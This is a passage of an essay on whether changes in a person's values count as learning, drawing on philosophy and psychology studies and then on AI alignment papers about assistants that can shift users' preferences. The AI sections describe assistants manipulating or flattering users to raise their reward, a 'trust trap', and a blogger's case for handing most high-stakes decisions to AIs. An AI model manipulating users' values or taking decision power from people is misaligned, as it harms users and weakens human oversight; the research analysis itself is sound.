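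Agreement about whether the process is sound ends when a change affects what a person counts as good judgement. Suppose a monastery asks novices to obey before they understand. A novice who values independent thought may see this as indoctrination when he arrives, but ten years later he may see his earlier independence as pride. He must decide whether to enter by the standards he already has, though he can ask the monks what they would count as a sign that they were wrong. If they can't name anything, he has some reason not to enter.

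### Ten approved steps

A process that a person approves of at every stage can still end badly by the standards she started with. Suppose a woman thinks she should volunteer at a shelter ten evenings a month. At every stage, she would approve of changing this number by one, but not by more. She comes to think that nine evenings are enough, then eight, and after ten steps she sees no reason to volunteer at all. Nobody has deceived her, and she could have stopped at any point, so each step meets Ammann's criteria. She approved of each step from the one before, but at the start she would have rejected a drop to eight evenings, let alone to none.

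If the result of a process of change binds a person because she approves of the process, then she would have to accept that result even if she learned in advance what it would be.

A defender of the process can say that she would be asking for special treatment. The woman who volunteered ten evenings had no more right to settle the matter than the woman who volunteered five, and she knew less about the shelter. If she accepts each step but rejects the total change only because it is large, she is judging the outcome rather than the process. Callard's sailors, who turn a rowboat into an airplane, could not build anything new if whoever first boarded the rowboat had to approve of the result.

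But at the start, the woman approved only one step, not all ten. Her approval would extend to the end only if she had also allowed each later self to approve the next step on her behalf. Once she sees that this could take her to zero evenings, she cannot allow it and still reject every change of more than one evening. If approving the first step were enough to approve them all, anyone who wanted to change her completely could divide the change into steps small enough for her to accept.

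This second answer is more convincing. A person can accept a procedure wherever it leads, as the loser of a fair election does, but she has to accept the procedure as a whole, knowing roughly how far it might take her. Approving each step separately is not the same as accepting the whole procedure.

Knowing about the chain should also affect whether she takes the first step. If every later self were certain to give up one more evening, agreeing to nine evenings would eventually leave her with none, and she should refuse. If instead each later self has a 90% chance of giving up one more evening and otherwise stops for good, the probability that she takes all nine remaining steps to zero is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. With a 50% chance at each step, it is about 0.2%. Ullmann-Margalit's advice to take small, reversible steps is therefore safer when one step does not make the next more likely.

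She could set a limit in advance, for instance by asking a friend to object if she falls below seven evenings. The friend would compare each new stage with the start as well as with the stage before. But a strict limit would let her present values decide after all, and her later self might resent it as the Russian landowner resented his document. A milder arrangement would require her to pause at seven and explain to the friend what had changed her mind.

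Her explanation matters because the changes all went the same way. If each step had been as likely to add an evening as to remove one, the probability of ten reductions in a row would have been 1 in 1,024. Something was probably pushing her towards zero. She may have been learning that the shelter did little good, or just getting tired.

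## Evidence on whether a change of values is learning

The woman who stopped volunteering might have learned that the shelter did little good, or she might just have been tired. To find out which, a friend could ask whether she had seen the change coming, whether other volunteers had reached the same view, and whether she still felt like herself. Psychologists have studied all three questions for much larger changes. Few set out to discover whether the people who changed had learned anything, so their results are only indirect evidence.

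### Foreseeing the change

Someone who has eaten green, red and purple grapes can guess how a yellow one will taste. In 2020, psychologists built a computer model of such guesses. The model sorts foods into nested categories, such as grapes within fruit, and assumes that foods of the same kind share shape and taste more reliably than colour. Given examples of green grapes and green broccoli, it predicted that a yellow, grape-shaped object would taste like a grape. The model can also assign a value to novelty itself, much as Paul's chooser values revelation.

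The model shows how a guess about something new can be reasonable, but not that people guess this way. It would provide little basis for a guess about an experience that resembled nothing in a person's past, and Paul says parenthood is such an experience. The model also predicts how a grape will taste to someone whose tastes stay the same.

People seem to be worse at predicting changes in themselves. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 how important ten basic values, such as success and security, were to them. Some participants then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to answer in ten years. The researchers compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 40-year-olds, because both concerned the same decade of life. On average, people predicted less change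 than those ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among the over-50s. The participants came from a television show's website and 82% of them were women, so they may not be typical.

Such a gap can arise without any mistake. Suppose a woman rates the importance of her career at 5 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best guess is still 5, so she seems to predict no change even though she is certain that her rating will move by 2. Someone who expects her values to change only through learning should often be in this position, because if she knew which way the evidence would move her rating, she should have moved it already.

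Quoidbach and colleagues tested this explanation by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" in the past decade and how much they would change in the next. Nobody had to name a direction, and the gap appeared again. People therefore seem to underestimate how much they will change, and not just to be unsure of the direction. But the researchers did not repeat this test for values.

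In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objected that the evidence for past change came from people's memories. The researchers could partly answer this for personality. In a national survey, 3,808 adults had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart, and the two tests agreed at 0.52 on a measure where 1 would mean no change. In the researchers' own sample, present personality agreed with remembered personality at 0.51 and with predicted personality at 0.65. People therefore remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. The researchers had no such check for values, and someone who now thinks her old values were mistaken may exaggerate how different they were.

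Researchers later disagreed about how well people in the same national survey had predicted their life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019) concluded that most people either predicted it accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the data and found that people systematically expected too little change. In their reply, Busseri and Harris (2020) reported that 56% of people in one comparison ended up less satisfied than they had predicted and 15% ended up more satisfied. In another comparison, the figures were 41% and 25%. Older adults instead expected too much decline.

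None of this settles how well people predict their values, since someone can become less satisfied while caring about the same things. The size of the illusion may also depend on culture. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes a later study in which Americans seemed particularly prone to it.

If people do underestimate changes in their values, it is harder for them to defer to their later values or give them weight, because they will probably assume those values are more like their present ones than they will be. But this does not show whether the change is learning, since a recruit to a cult may be as unable to predict what he will come to believe as a student is to predict what a course will convince her of.

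Poor foresight may also explain a finding that seemed to count against Paul's view. Reuter and Messerli's surveys suggested that what an experience is like plays only a minor role in many people's decisions. Chituc, Paul and Crockett, in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, propose that people weight a criterion by how easy it is to evaluate rather than how important it is. A prospective parent might then focus on money because she can calculate it, even if what parenthood feels like will matter more to her.

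### Agreement afterwards

People mostly approve of their biggest decisions in retrospect. In *An investigation of big life decisions*, Camilleri (2023) asked 658 American adults to describe their ten biggest decisions and rate each from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Family decisions averaged 4.27 and relationship decisions 3.92. Self-destructive decisions, such as beginning an addiction, averaged 2.71, so people do not approve of everything they have done. This matters because, as the calculation about approval showed, approval is informative only if it follows bad changes less often than good ones.

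But some of the highest ratings went to decisions about pursuing a philosophy, ideology or religion. People who adopt incompatible creeds cannot all be right, although each may have found a community or a sense of purpose. Their approval is therefore better evidence that they like their new lives than that their new values are correct.

Camilleri also found that people rated their decision about whether to marry more highly when it was harder to undo. They may have come to like a choice they could not change, but a good marriage is also hard to leave. People also tend to recall positive events and to like an option more once they have chosen it, which makes the ratings harder to interpret.

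These averages do not compare parents with childless people either, because the category "have or adopt a child" included decisions not to have or adopt one. A high average can also hide a minority who regret their choice, and some parents say they would not have children if they could choose again. A regretful parent knows what parenthood is like as well as a contented one does. Both may have learned something about how parenthood suits them, but they cannot both have discovered how good it is for everyone. Moss's objection to survey averages suggests that a prospective parent would need to know which of them she resembles.

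Strong agreement can also be misleading. People who live with a disability often rate their lives more highly than non-disabled people expect. Suppose a woman loses the use of her legs and finds that she can still do the work she loves. She has corrected a false prediction. If she also stops caring about mountaineering, her values have changed. Either would raise her rating of her life, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from the rating alone.

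Satisfaction may not even show that a person chose well. In a conceptual paper from 2024, Shahar Hechtlinger and colleagues analysed personal narratives, books, online forums and news articles about transformative decisions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025), they identified five dimensions: conflicting considerations, change of self, uncertainty about what the outcome will be like, irreversibility and risk. They also suggested simple strategies, such as counting the reasons for and against each option without weighing them. The paper describes these decisions but does not measure whether people who make the same one agree about its worth.

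A later preprint from the same team, *How people make the most important decisions in their lives*, reports five studies across the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany. People mostly relied on simple strategies, which were associated with outcomes as satisfying as those of complex deliberation. This may be because simple strategies work just as well when so much is unknown, or because people come to be satisfied with whatever they have chosen.

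The best evidence on a shared experience comes from festivals. *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings* (Yudkin, Prosser and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys, conducted over several years, of about 1,200 people at events in the US and the UK, including Burning Man in Nevada. The researchers also surveyed 600 people before an event, 1,866 in the four weeks afterwards and 710 after six months. At the events, 63% said the experience had transformed them at least somewhat, and 20% said it had done so absolutely. Six months later the figures were 73% and 27%. However, the two groups were mostly different people, and those who felt transformed may have been more willing to answer another survey.

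The festivalgoers often described something that sounds like learning. One of the most common reports was of perceiving something new about other people. With each day on site, participants also became more willing to spend their free time doing favours for socially distant people, though these favours were hypothetical. When the researchers gave participants ten prize tickets to keep or share with a stranger, they gave away 62% on average, compared with about 28% of the stake in similar laboratory games, but the share they gave did not increase over time. They may have been so generous from the start that they had little room to give more, or their attitudes may have changed more than their behaviour.

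Expectations account for some of the reported transformation, since people who expected or wanted to be transformed were more likely to say that they had been. But 47% of those who had not even somewhat expected it reported being at least somewhat transformed, so it is unlikely that participants were only reporting what they had come for.

A shared influence is harder to rule out. The festivalgoers were mostly liberal and had spent days together at events with their own customs. Yudkin and colleagues speculate that such gatherings amplify the morality of the local culture. The same intense experience that went with a feeling of connection to all humanity at these festivals might, in cultures that prize loyalty, strengthen people's attachment to their own group. If so, the feeling would be poor evidence that people had discovered how much strangers matter. Researchers could test this by bringing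 people with different starting values to the same event. Their views should move closer together if they learn something about strangers, and further apart if the event amplifies what they already believe.

### Changes that feel like a loss of self

A person may accept that an experience will teach her something and still fear that it will replace her with someone else. *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017) measured which changes people see this way. In the first study, 292 participants imagined changes in 40 of their own characteristics and rated each change from 0 (they would really be themselves) to 100 (they would not be themselves at all). When the researchers did not say whether a change was for better or worse, ratings averaged 63 for moral changes, 48 for personality, 37 for preferences and 26 for memories.

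The direction of a change also mattered. Across all the characteristics, worsening averaged 50 and improvement 27, with the largest difference for morality and personality. This supports the earlier objection to treating a feeling of impending loss as an independent reason to refuse a change.

Expectations had a similar effect. In a second study, with 299 people, the decline of a trait scored 72 if the person had expected the trait to stay the same and 39 if they had expected it to decline. The participants had chosen the traits themselves, and people mostly expect different kinds of traits to decline than to last, but the pattern held in a further study that accounted for the kind of trait and its current level. If expectations themselves reduce the sense of loss, a man who has often heard that parenthood makes people boring may mind less when he imagines becoming boring himself, although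 he would change just as much.

People can feel less like themselves because they have not changed. In the third study, 310 people considered a trait they wanted to improve. Staying the same scored 33 for feeling less like themselves, compared with 15 for improving. This fits Callard's account of aspiration, in which someone like Bill already guides himself by the listener he hopes to become.

People may also consider what else would change along with a trait. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* proposes that a person's identity depends on how she thinks her characteristics cause one another. For instance, a woman might believe that her choice of friends, her work and her politics all come from her love of independence. She would then think that losing it would change who she is more than losing her taste for jazz would. The 2020 chapter *How Personal Theories of the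 Self Shape Beliefs about Personal Continuity* reviews experiments on this idea and adds that how disruptive a change seems will affect whether people choose it and how they cope with it.

All these studies concern how people imagine changes beforehand. The festivalgoers, however, were reporting on an experience they were having. They said much more often that they saw something new in others than that they felt like a different person. This would make sense if they had learned something. But people who welcome a change tend not to see it as a break from who they were, so the festivalgoers might have said the same if their values had merely shifted in a direction they liked.

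Another set of online experiments, by the psychologists who built the grape model, compared changes in preferences with changes in beliefs. Participants imagined two doors, one leading to a mild electric shock and the other to a puppy they could pet. In one version, a button would make the puppy even more pleasant for five minutes, and 71% of 79 people said they would press it. In another, the button would make the shock more pleasant than the puppy, and 48% of 64 people said they would press it. In a third, participants did not know which door was which, and the button would make them certain that the puppy was behind the left door without giving them any information. Only 38% of 64 people said they would press that button.

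People were clearly more willing to strengthen a preference than to reverse it. Their willingness to reverse a preference also differed from their willingness to acquire a baseless belief, but with so few participants, that difference could be due to chance. It would be worth testing with more people, because someone who thinks of her values as beliefs about what is good should be as wary of reversing a preference as of acquiring a baseless belief.

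In another of these experiments, 107 people considered a device that could make them happier but less intelligent, or more intelligent but less happy. About half chose to change neither, 28% chose more happiness and 21.5% chose more intelligence. Participants willing to give up some intelligence thought that losing it would change them less. They may have accepted the loss because it seemed minor, or their desire to be happier may have led them to see it that way.

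How someone makes a choice also affects whether people think it reflects who that person is. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, ran five experiments with 177 to 654 participants each. People thought that some kinds of decision should rest more on intuition and others more on deliberation. They also inferred that someone who had followed intuition was being more authentic, most strongly for the kinds of decision where they recommended intuition. Varying the importance of authenticity changed how far people recommended intuition and how far they endorsed advice from human experts or algorithms.

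None of this shows that intuition is a good guide to what people will value later, and people don't always side with intuition. *The Head, Heart, and Soul* notes that in some studies people treat deliberation as the more authentic process, and argues that their beliefs about a "true self" explain the difference. If a mother's gut feeling and her considered judgement disagree about whether parenthood has improved her, these studies can help predict which one people will consider more authentically hers, but they don't show which one is right.

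### Following people in and out

To separate learning from adaptation, researchers would need to follow people who enter a way of life and then leave it. Suppose people rate life in the army at 4 before they join and at 8 while they serve. If they still rate it at 8 several years after leaving, they were not just making the best of their circumstances. If the rating falls back to 4, adaptation is a more likely explanation, although they may have forgotten what they knew.

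The researchers should study people who serve for a fixed term rather than people who leave by choice, because those who like the army are more likely to stay, and they should keep in touch with anyone who drops out early. They would also need a comparison group of people who wanted to join but could not, since people's values may change during those years anyway.

A stronger design would have people try two ways of life in opposite orders. A lottery might assign one group to spend two years on a farm and then two in a city, and a second group to do the reverse. If people learn what each way of life is worth by living it, both groups should end up with similar ratings, perhaps 8 for the farm and 6 for the city. If they only adapt to where they are, each group should prefer the place where it lived last.

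Even if both groups preferred the farm, the farmers might have been more persuasive than the city dwellers. To check this, the researchers could send people to several farms whose residents hold different views about country life. They could also give some volunteers the residents' arguments without a stay, and others a stay with as little argument as possible. If only those who heard the arguments came to prefer the farm, however much they had seen of farm life, persuasion would be the better explanation. The researchers should also ask questions with checkable answers, such as how lonely newcomers will feel after six months. People who had learned about farm life should predict this better than those who had merely come to like it, though a good forecaster could still be wrong about how much loneliness matters.

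Nobody could run this experiment on parenthood, because a parent whose child has grown up is still a parent. The nearest case may be foster carers, whose placements often end for reasons they do not control. Researchers could ask them before, during and long after a placement how they weigh caring for a child against their work and friends. But a carer may go on loving the child after the placement ends, and if she still says the placement was worthwhile, her answer may express that love as much as anything she learned.

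## Models of an AI that can change its user's preferences

The developers of an AI assistant have to decide how to treat a change in a user's values, even though researchers can leave open whether a foster carer has learned something or only come to love the child. The developers train the assistant to maximise an objective, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the rule has to use a particular person's values at a particular time.

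*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant may have helped to change her mind. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries achieves this better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

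One answer is that the assistant should serve the preferences Alice would have if she were better informed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think this works when preferences change through learning. If Alice discovers that her doctor misread a test, her new preference is the better guide. But people's preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or transformation, and in those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. For such *genuine value change*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an AI should simply serve current preferences, because the AI might shift those preferences in undesirable ways. Adding up a person's preferences from different times requires deciding how much weight to give each time, and treats the person as a collection of moments.

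### A reward function that can shift

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function* scores each action in each situation, and developers usually assume a person has only one. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind she could be in. A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, since current methods for learning what people want cannot cleanly separate the three. At each step, the AI's action can change both the world and the person's state of mind.

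Any of her reward functions can score any step, including steps she lives through in a different state of mind. If one plan is best under all of them, it doesn't matter which reward function the AI uses. If no plan is best under all of them, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates seeing them at −100 and the AI doing nothing at 10. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and the AI doing nothing at −100. If the AI stops showing him the theories, his original preferences return.

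Suppose the AI maximises the total of Bob's scores, using whichever reward function he has at each step. Over two steps, conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing scores 20, so the AI does nothing. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions where the person can't return to the first after changing to the second. If influence leads to a higher average reward in the long run than any plan without it, an AI that maximises this total and plans far enough ahead will influence the person.

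Making the AI plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait attracts attention immediately and reduces readers' trust in a website only later, so a short-sighted system will show clickbait that a far-sighted one may avoid.

### Eight objectives

In a simpler case, if an AI leaves a user alone, she keeps her present values and scores her life 5. If it influences her, her life will score 2 by her old values and 9 by her new ones. An AI that maximises the score by her initial values leaves her alone, because 5 is higher than 2, while one that maximises the score by her final values influences her, because 9 is higher than 5. The two AIs could choose differently even with the same accurate information about her.

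A weighted combination, as in Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution, would give influence a score of 2 + 7*w*, where *w* is the weight of her new values. The AI would then influence her if *w* were greater than 3/7.

The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, on the assumption that the scores are yearly and that her new values take over after the first year.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | What it does to this user | Similar philosophical view |
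|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The score by the values she starts with | Leaves her alone | Present values should decide |
| Final reward | The score by the values she ends up with | Influences her | Later values deserve complete deference |
| Real-time reward | Each year's score by the values she holds that year | Influences her if it plans for two years or more (11 against 10) | Bykvist's view that the person leading a life should judge it |
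| Myopic reward | The next step's score by her current values | Leaves her alone | Present values, applied one step at a time, as in drifting |
| Natural shifts reward | The score by the values she would have had without the AI | Leaves her alone | Only some processes produce values that count |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how her values develop | Leaves her alone | The process of change should be judged, with a ban on AI influence |
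| Privileged reward | The score by one reward function that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Objectivism about value |
| ParetoUD | Benefits that none of her possible reward functions rates below inaction | Leaves her alone | Ullmann-Margalit's refusal to rank one rationality base above another |

Most of these objectives protect this user, but they fail in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, and the AI maximises initial reward, it will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to doubt the theories. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

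An AI that optimizes initial reward can also change someone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. He initially scores poetry highest, so the AI pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though, once he is an unhappy poet, he scores every step −10. Derek would keep his ambition without the AI, so optimizing natural shifts reward has the same result.

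Final reward gives an AI the most freedom to influence people, because it gives no weight to the earlier self's view. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward. People compare answers after reading them, so they can prefer an answer because it flattered or misled them. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement are closer to real-time reward, because they count clicks as they happen.

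The constrained objective avoids such influence, but it would also stop an AI tutor or therapist from doing much of its job. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it permits only inaction. Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right reward function, but the disagreement is about which one is right.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD to permit good influence without settling that disagreement. The AI may follow a plan only if the plan scores at least as well as doing nothing on every reward function the person could come to have. It must then choose a permitted plan for which no other permitted plan scores higher on one of those functions without scoring lower on another. They acknowledge that this is often too cautious. Any state of mind that the AI could produce, however unreasonable, can rule out a plan, and in Bob's case only inaction is permitted.

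ParetoUD can also permit too much. It would permit the nudge that Pettigrew rejects in his Unhappy Parent case, if the nudge is judged by the man's values before and after he adopts. ParetoUD doesn't account for the sharp fall in how much the man values everything, because it compares options only within each set of values.

### Identical numbers for Bob and Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She does not want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no objective that uses only these numbers can lead the AI to do both.

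The model leaves out relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is good for Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that designers could include every relevant fact for an AI that works in many different settings. Many of the missing facts concern how the change happens, including how far the person directs it and whether they can stop it, which are Ammann's criteria for a legitimate change. This is a good reason to limit how the AI may change preferences, in addition to giving it an objective to maximise.

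### Limiting how far an AI changes someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction often, since doing nothing always passes its test. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should regulate that influence. Their proposed system maximises an estimate of a person's well-being over a whole course of events, within certain constraints.

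One constraint, *reflective endorsement*, gives the person's final preferences a say:

dissatisfaction with the course of events, by her final preferences ≤ a tolerance set in advance

Her dissatisfaction is high if she would have preferred a readily available alternative. An AI can keep it low by changing her preferences. In the small example, the influenced user scores her life 9 and may have no complaint. The estimate of well-being does not reliably prevent this, because it includes how well her preferences are satisfied.

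The main protection comes from a second constraint, *bounded influence*. It limits how far the preferences she would be expected to have under the AI can differ from those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention, both at any moment and cumulatively over time. Suppose her old values are at 0 on a line and her new ones at 1. If the baseline would leave her at 0 and the limit is 0.3, the AI cannot take her all the way to the new values. Small steps would not get around the limit, since the AI must measure each one from the baseline.

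The AI could still use the permitted 0.3 to make her easier to satisfy. The formula also compares only average preferences. An AI with an even chance of pushing her to 1 or to −1 would leave her average at 0, so the formula would register no influence. Designers could fix this by comparing the full range of preferences she might end up with. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and limit, which designers would still have to make. In education, for instance, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor, who may change a student a great deal.

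The other constraints help in some cases. *Epistemic integrity* requires that the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not be expected to become less accurate, which rules out deceiving her about facts. But it doesn't cover moral disagreement, so an AI could change her values through praise or selective attention as long as this did not make her factual beliefs less accurate. *Inner coherence* limits conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values, but a cult member whose every wish serves the cult might easily satisfy it.

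When the AI is unsure what a person wants, it should also preserve her ability to shape her own future. This would make a bad change easier to reverse, although Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this requirement. Together, the constraints could limit how much approval an AI produces by changing someone, but the AI could still benefit from any approval it produces within those limits.

### Assistants that keep up with their users

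An assistant can also do harm by holding on to values that its user is outgrowing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with three quantities: the user's values *V*, the assistant's picture of those values *M*, and the values *E* that would best suit current social conditions. For a single user:

change in *V* = α × (*M* − *V*) + *w* × (*E* − *V*)

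change in *M* = λ × (*V* − *M*)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her, *w* is how quickly she learns from her surroundings, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. If social conditions move at a steady speed *v*, she ends up behind them by a distance of:

*v* × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × *w*)

With *w* at 0.05 and λ at 0.1, she trails by 20*v* if the assistant has no pull, 40*v* if α is 0.1, and 120*v* if α is 0.5. If α is 0.5 and λ is also raised to 0.5, she trails by 40*v*, because the assistant's picture of her is less out of date.

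The gap between the user and the assistant's picture of her settles at *v* ÷ λ however strong the pull is, so an assistant that holds her back more doesn't seem to understand her any less. Users in the model rely on an assistant that matches their values, so they may go on trusting it while both fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. Flattery hides any remaining mismatch, which makes the trap harder to escape.

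One proposal is that the assistant should weaken its pull on the user and update its picture of her faster when she falls behind social conditions. In a simulation of a sudden change in those conditions, an assistant with a strong, fixed pull keeps the user near her old values, while one that adapts in this way lets her catch up.

Faster updating alone would not stop an assistant from producing the approval that keeps people using it. The assistant can make its model of a user more accurate by learning about her or by changing her to fit the model. An update records her current values as hers even if the assistant caused them to change. Such an assistant acts much as if present values should decide, and reapplies that rule at each update. Tomašev and colleagues, citing Pettigrew, object that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to a user's future selves. Faster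 updating does not meet this objection, because the assistant still takes new values into account only after the user has them.

Weakening the pull is a better safeguard because it depends on social conditions, not on the user's approval. This is closer to objectivism, except that the standard is what suits society at the time. But the model assumes that society is moving in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues admit that it cannot distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, and that attachment to older values might protect people if society began to abandon human rights. In that situation, their adaptive assistant would become less attached to those values.

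Developers would also need a measurable proxy for *E*. If they used satisfaction with the assistant, the assistant could again produce the approval they judged it by. Even a measure of society's values might not be independent of the assistants. In one version of the model, *E* partly follows the population's average values, so an assistant's pull on its users slows social change. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from their surroundings, *E* moves half as fast as outside change when assistants have no pull, and a third as fast as outside change when α equals λ.

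### The standard of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an assistant by standards for its role instead of by its user's preferences. A good assistant would help the user make an informed choice, and would not pretend to know the answer when the choice is hard. It would let the user's values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. The woman deciding whether to adopt could use such an assistant to find out what parenthood involves, and it would not steer her towards whichever life she would rate more highly afterwards.

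This has an advantage over relying on the user's approval, because other people help to set the standards and an assistant cannot meet them just by pleasing her. But those people have to decide what counts as manipulation, a question Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave to society. They suggest training assistants on human judgements of good assistance. If the judges read only an assistant's finished answers, it could learn to win their approval too. The judges would need to see how the assistant had influenced its users over time, and at least some judges should not have relied on it themselves.

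## Whether to endorse AI-driven reflection in advance

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a good assistant helps an individual user think and leaves her to decide what to value. Some proposals give AI systems a much larger role, in which they would help work out what humanity should value, or work it out alone, and someone would then act on the answer. People would have to agree to this before they knew the answer, much as someone chooses to become a parent before knowing what she will care about as one.

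### What people would be agreeing to

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. People would not have to do any reflecting themselves.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mentions a *long reflection* as one possible form of *viatopia*, a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In a viatopia, the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions. AI could support the deliberation. MacAskill thinks committing today to one vision of the future would be a great mistake, because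 people have almost no idea what the best future would look like.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes furthest, proposing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs eventually make most high-stakes decisions and revise their own values as they reflect. Under this proposal, the AIs should follow objective moral truths if there are any. If there are none, they should compromise between the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up with one moral theory, 30% with a second and 20% with a third, the AIs would decide like a parliament with seats in those proportions.

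The handover should wait until there is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They must also be good at philosophy, willing to change their minds, stable in what they want and far more intelligent than people, and they must have a record of good decisions when the stakes were lower.

Bentham's Bulldog approvingly quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, on the ethics it hopes Claude will follow. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a true, universal ethics if one exists. If not, Claude should follow the consensus that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grew in ways their adherents endorsed. If there is no such consensus either, Claude should follow the ideals in the document quoted, refined by reflection that people committed to those ideals at the start "would readily endorse". This condition gives the values held before reflection some authority over the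 process, though the endorsement is hypothetical.

What people cannot know in advance differs between the three proposals:

| Proposal | The conclusions | The reasons for them | What it is like to hold the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | Unknown until the AI has made its prediction | Possibly too complex for anyone alive to follow | Perhaps nobody ever finds out, since the idealised people may never exist |
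| Long reflection | Unknown until people reach them | People learn them as they go | Those who take part, or their descendants, find out |
| Handing decisions to AIs | The AIs can announce them | The AIs know them, but people may not follow them | People may never hold the values at all |

Not knowing the conclusions in advance is the least troubling of the three kinds of ignorance. People trust a calculator before they know the answer because they understand what a sum is and can check other sums. Someone who hears a conclusion but cannot follow the reasons has to rely on testimony, as a patient does with a doctor, though patients at least know that they want to get well. The third kind, which Paul describes, is not knowing what it is like to hold the new values. It seems to matter most when people will come to hold those values themselves, but it also matters to someone who has to live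 in a world that others have arranged by values she has never held.

### The case for endorsing it

Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to become better decision-makers than people. They could be more virtuous, because developers can train them with morality in mind, whereas humans evolved without that aim. They could also be more intelligent and faster, and speed might matter if technology starts to change more quickly than people can deliberate.

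Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a *compromise* world, arranged by a bargain between reasonable values, would have less than 10% of the value of an *optimal* world, arranged by the right values, and that an *unguided* world, resembling the present, would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If so, leaving things as they are would forfeit more than 99% of what the future could be worth. Nobody could measure these percentages, but disagreements about population show how such a gap might arise. On one theory, a world is better the more total welfare it contains. On another, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level. A world that is ideal by the first theory might be full of lives below that level, which would make it worse than nothing by the second theory.

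Humanity's moral record also counts in favour of a change. Most past societies discriminated, tortured prisoners and launched needless wars, and it would be surprising if the present one were the first to make no serious mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that people are making one about the suffering of wild animals, which most have never considered. An AI adviser could point this out, but people might ignore the advice, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants the AIs to decide and not only to advise.

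Refusing to reflect is also risky, because new technology could make present values permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's series, describes how a dominant power might do this. The power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in control of the police and the army, and store copies in several places. It could periodically reload the original AI to check that later versions still had the same goal. Rulers might also live indefinitely or copy their minds, which would have let Stalin make every officer in his army a copy of himself. Ordinary people might make their own beliefs permanent, as when a religious zealot makes himself unable to doubt. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If morality advances in the same way, immortal rulers and successors designed to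 agree with them could end moral progress.

The essay borrows a definition on which a feature of the future is *locked in* once how it will turn out becomes far less uncertain. By that definition, handing decisions to a reflective AI might lock in very little, because nobody knows what the AI will conclude. But people could still lose the power to change course. A society that wants to remain in charge of its future therefore has to do more than avoid lock-in in this sense.

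Bentham's Bulldog presents the danger of lock-in as a dilemma. Keeping today's values roughly as they are in the long run would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. But if values change without guidance, they will probably drift towards whichever values spread most easily, and those may be as alien to people today as anything an AI would conclude. So the strangeness of an AI's conclusions is no reason to prefer human control.

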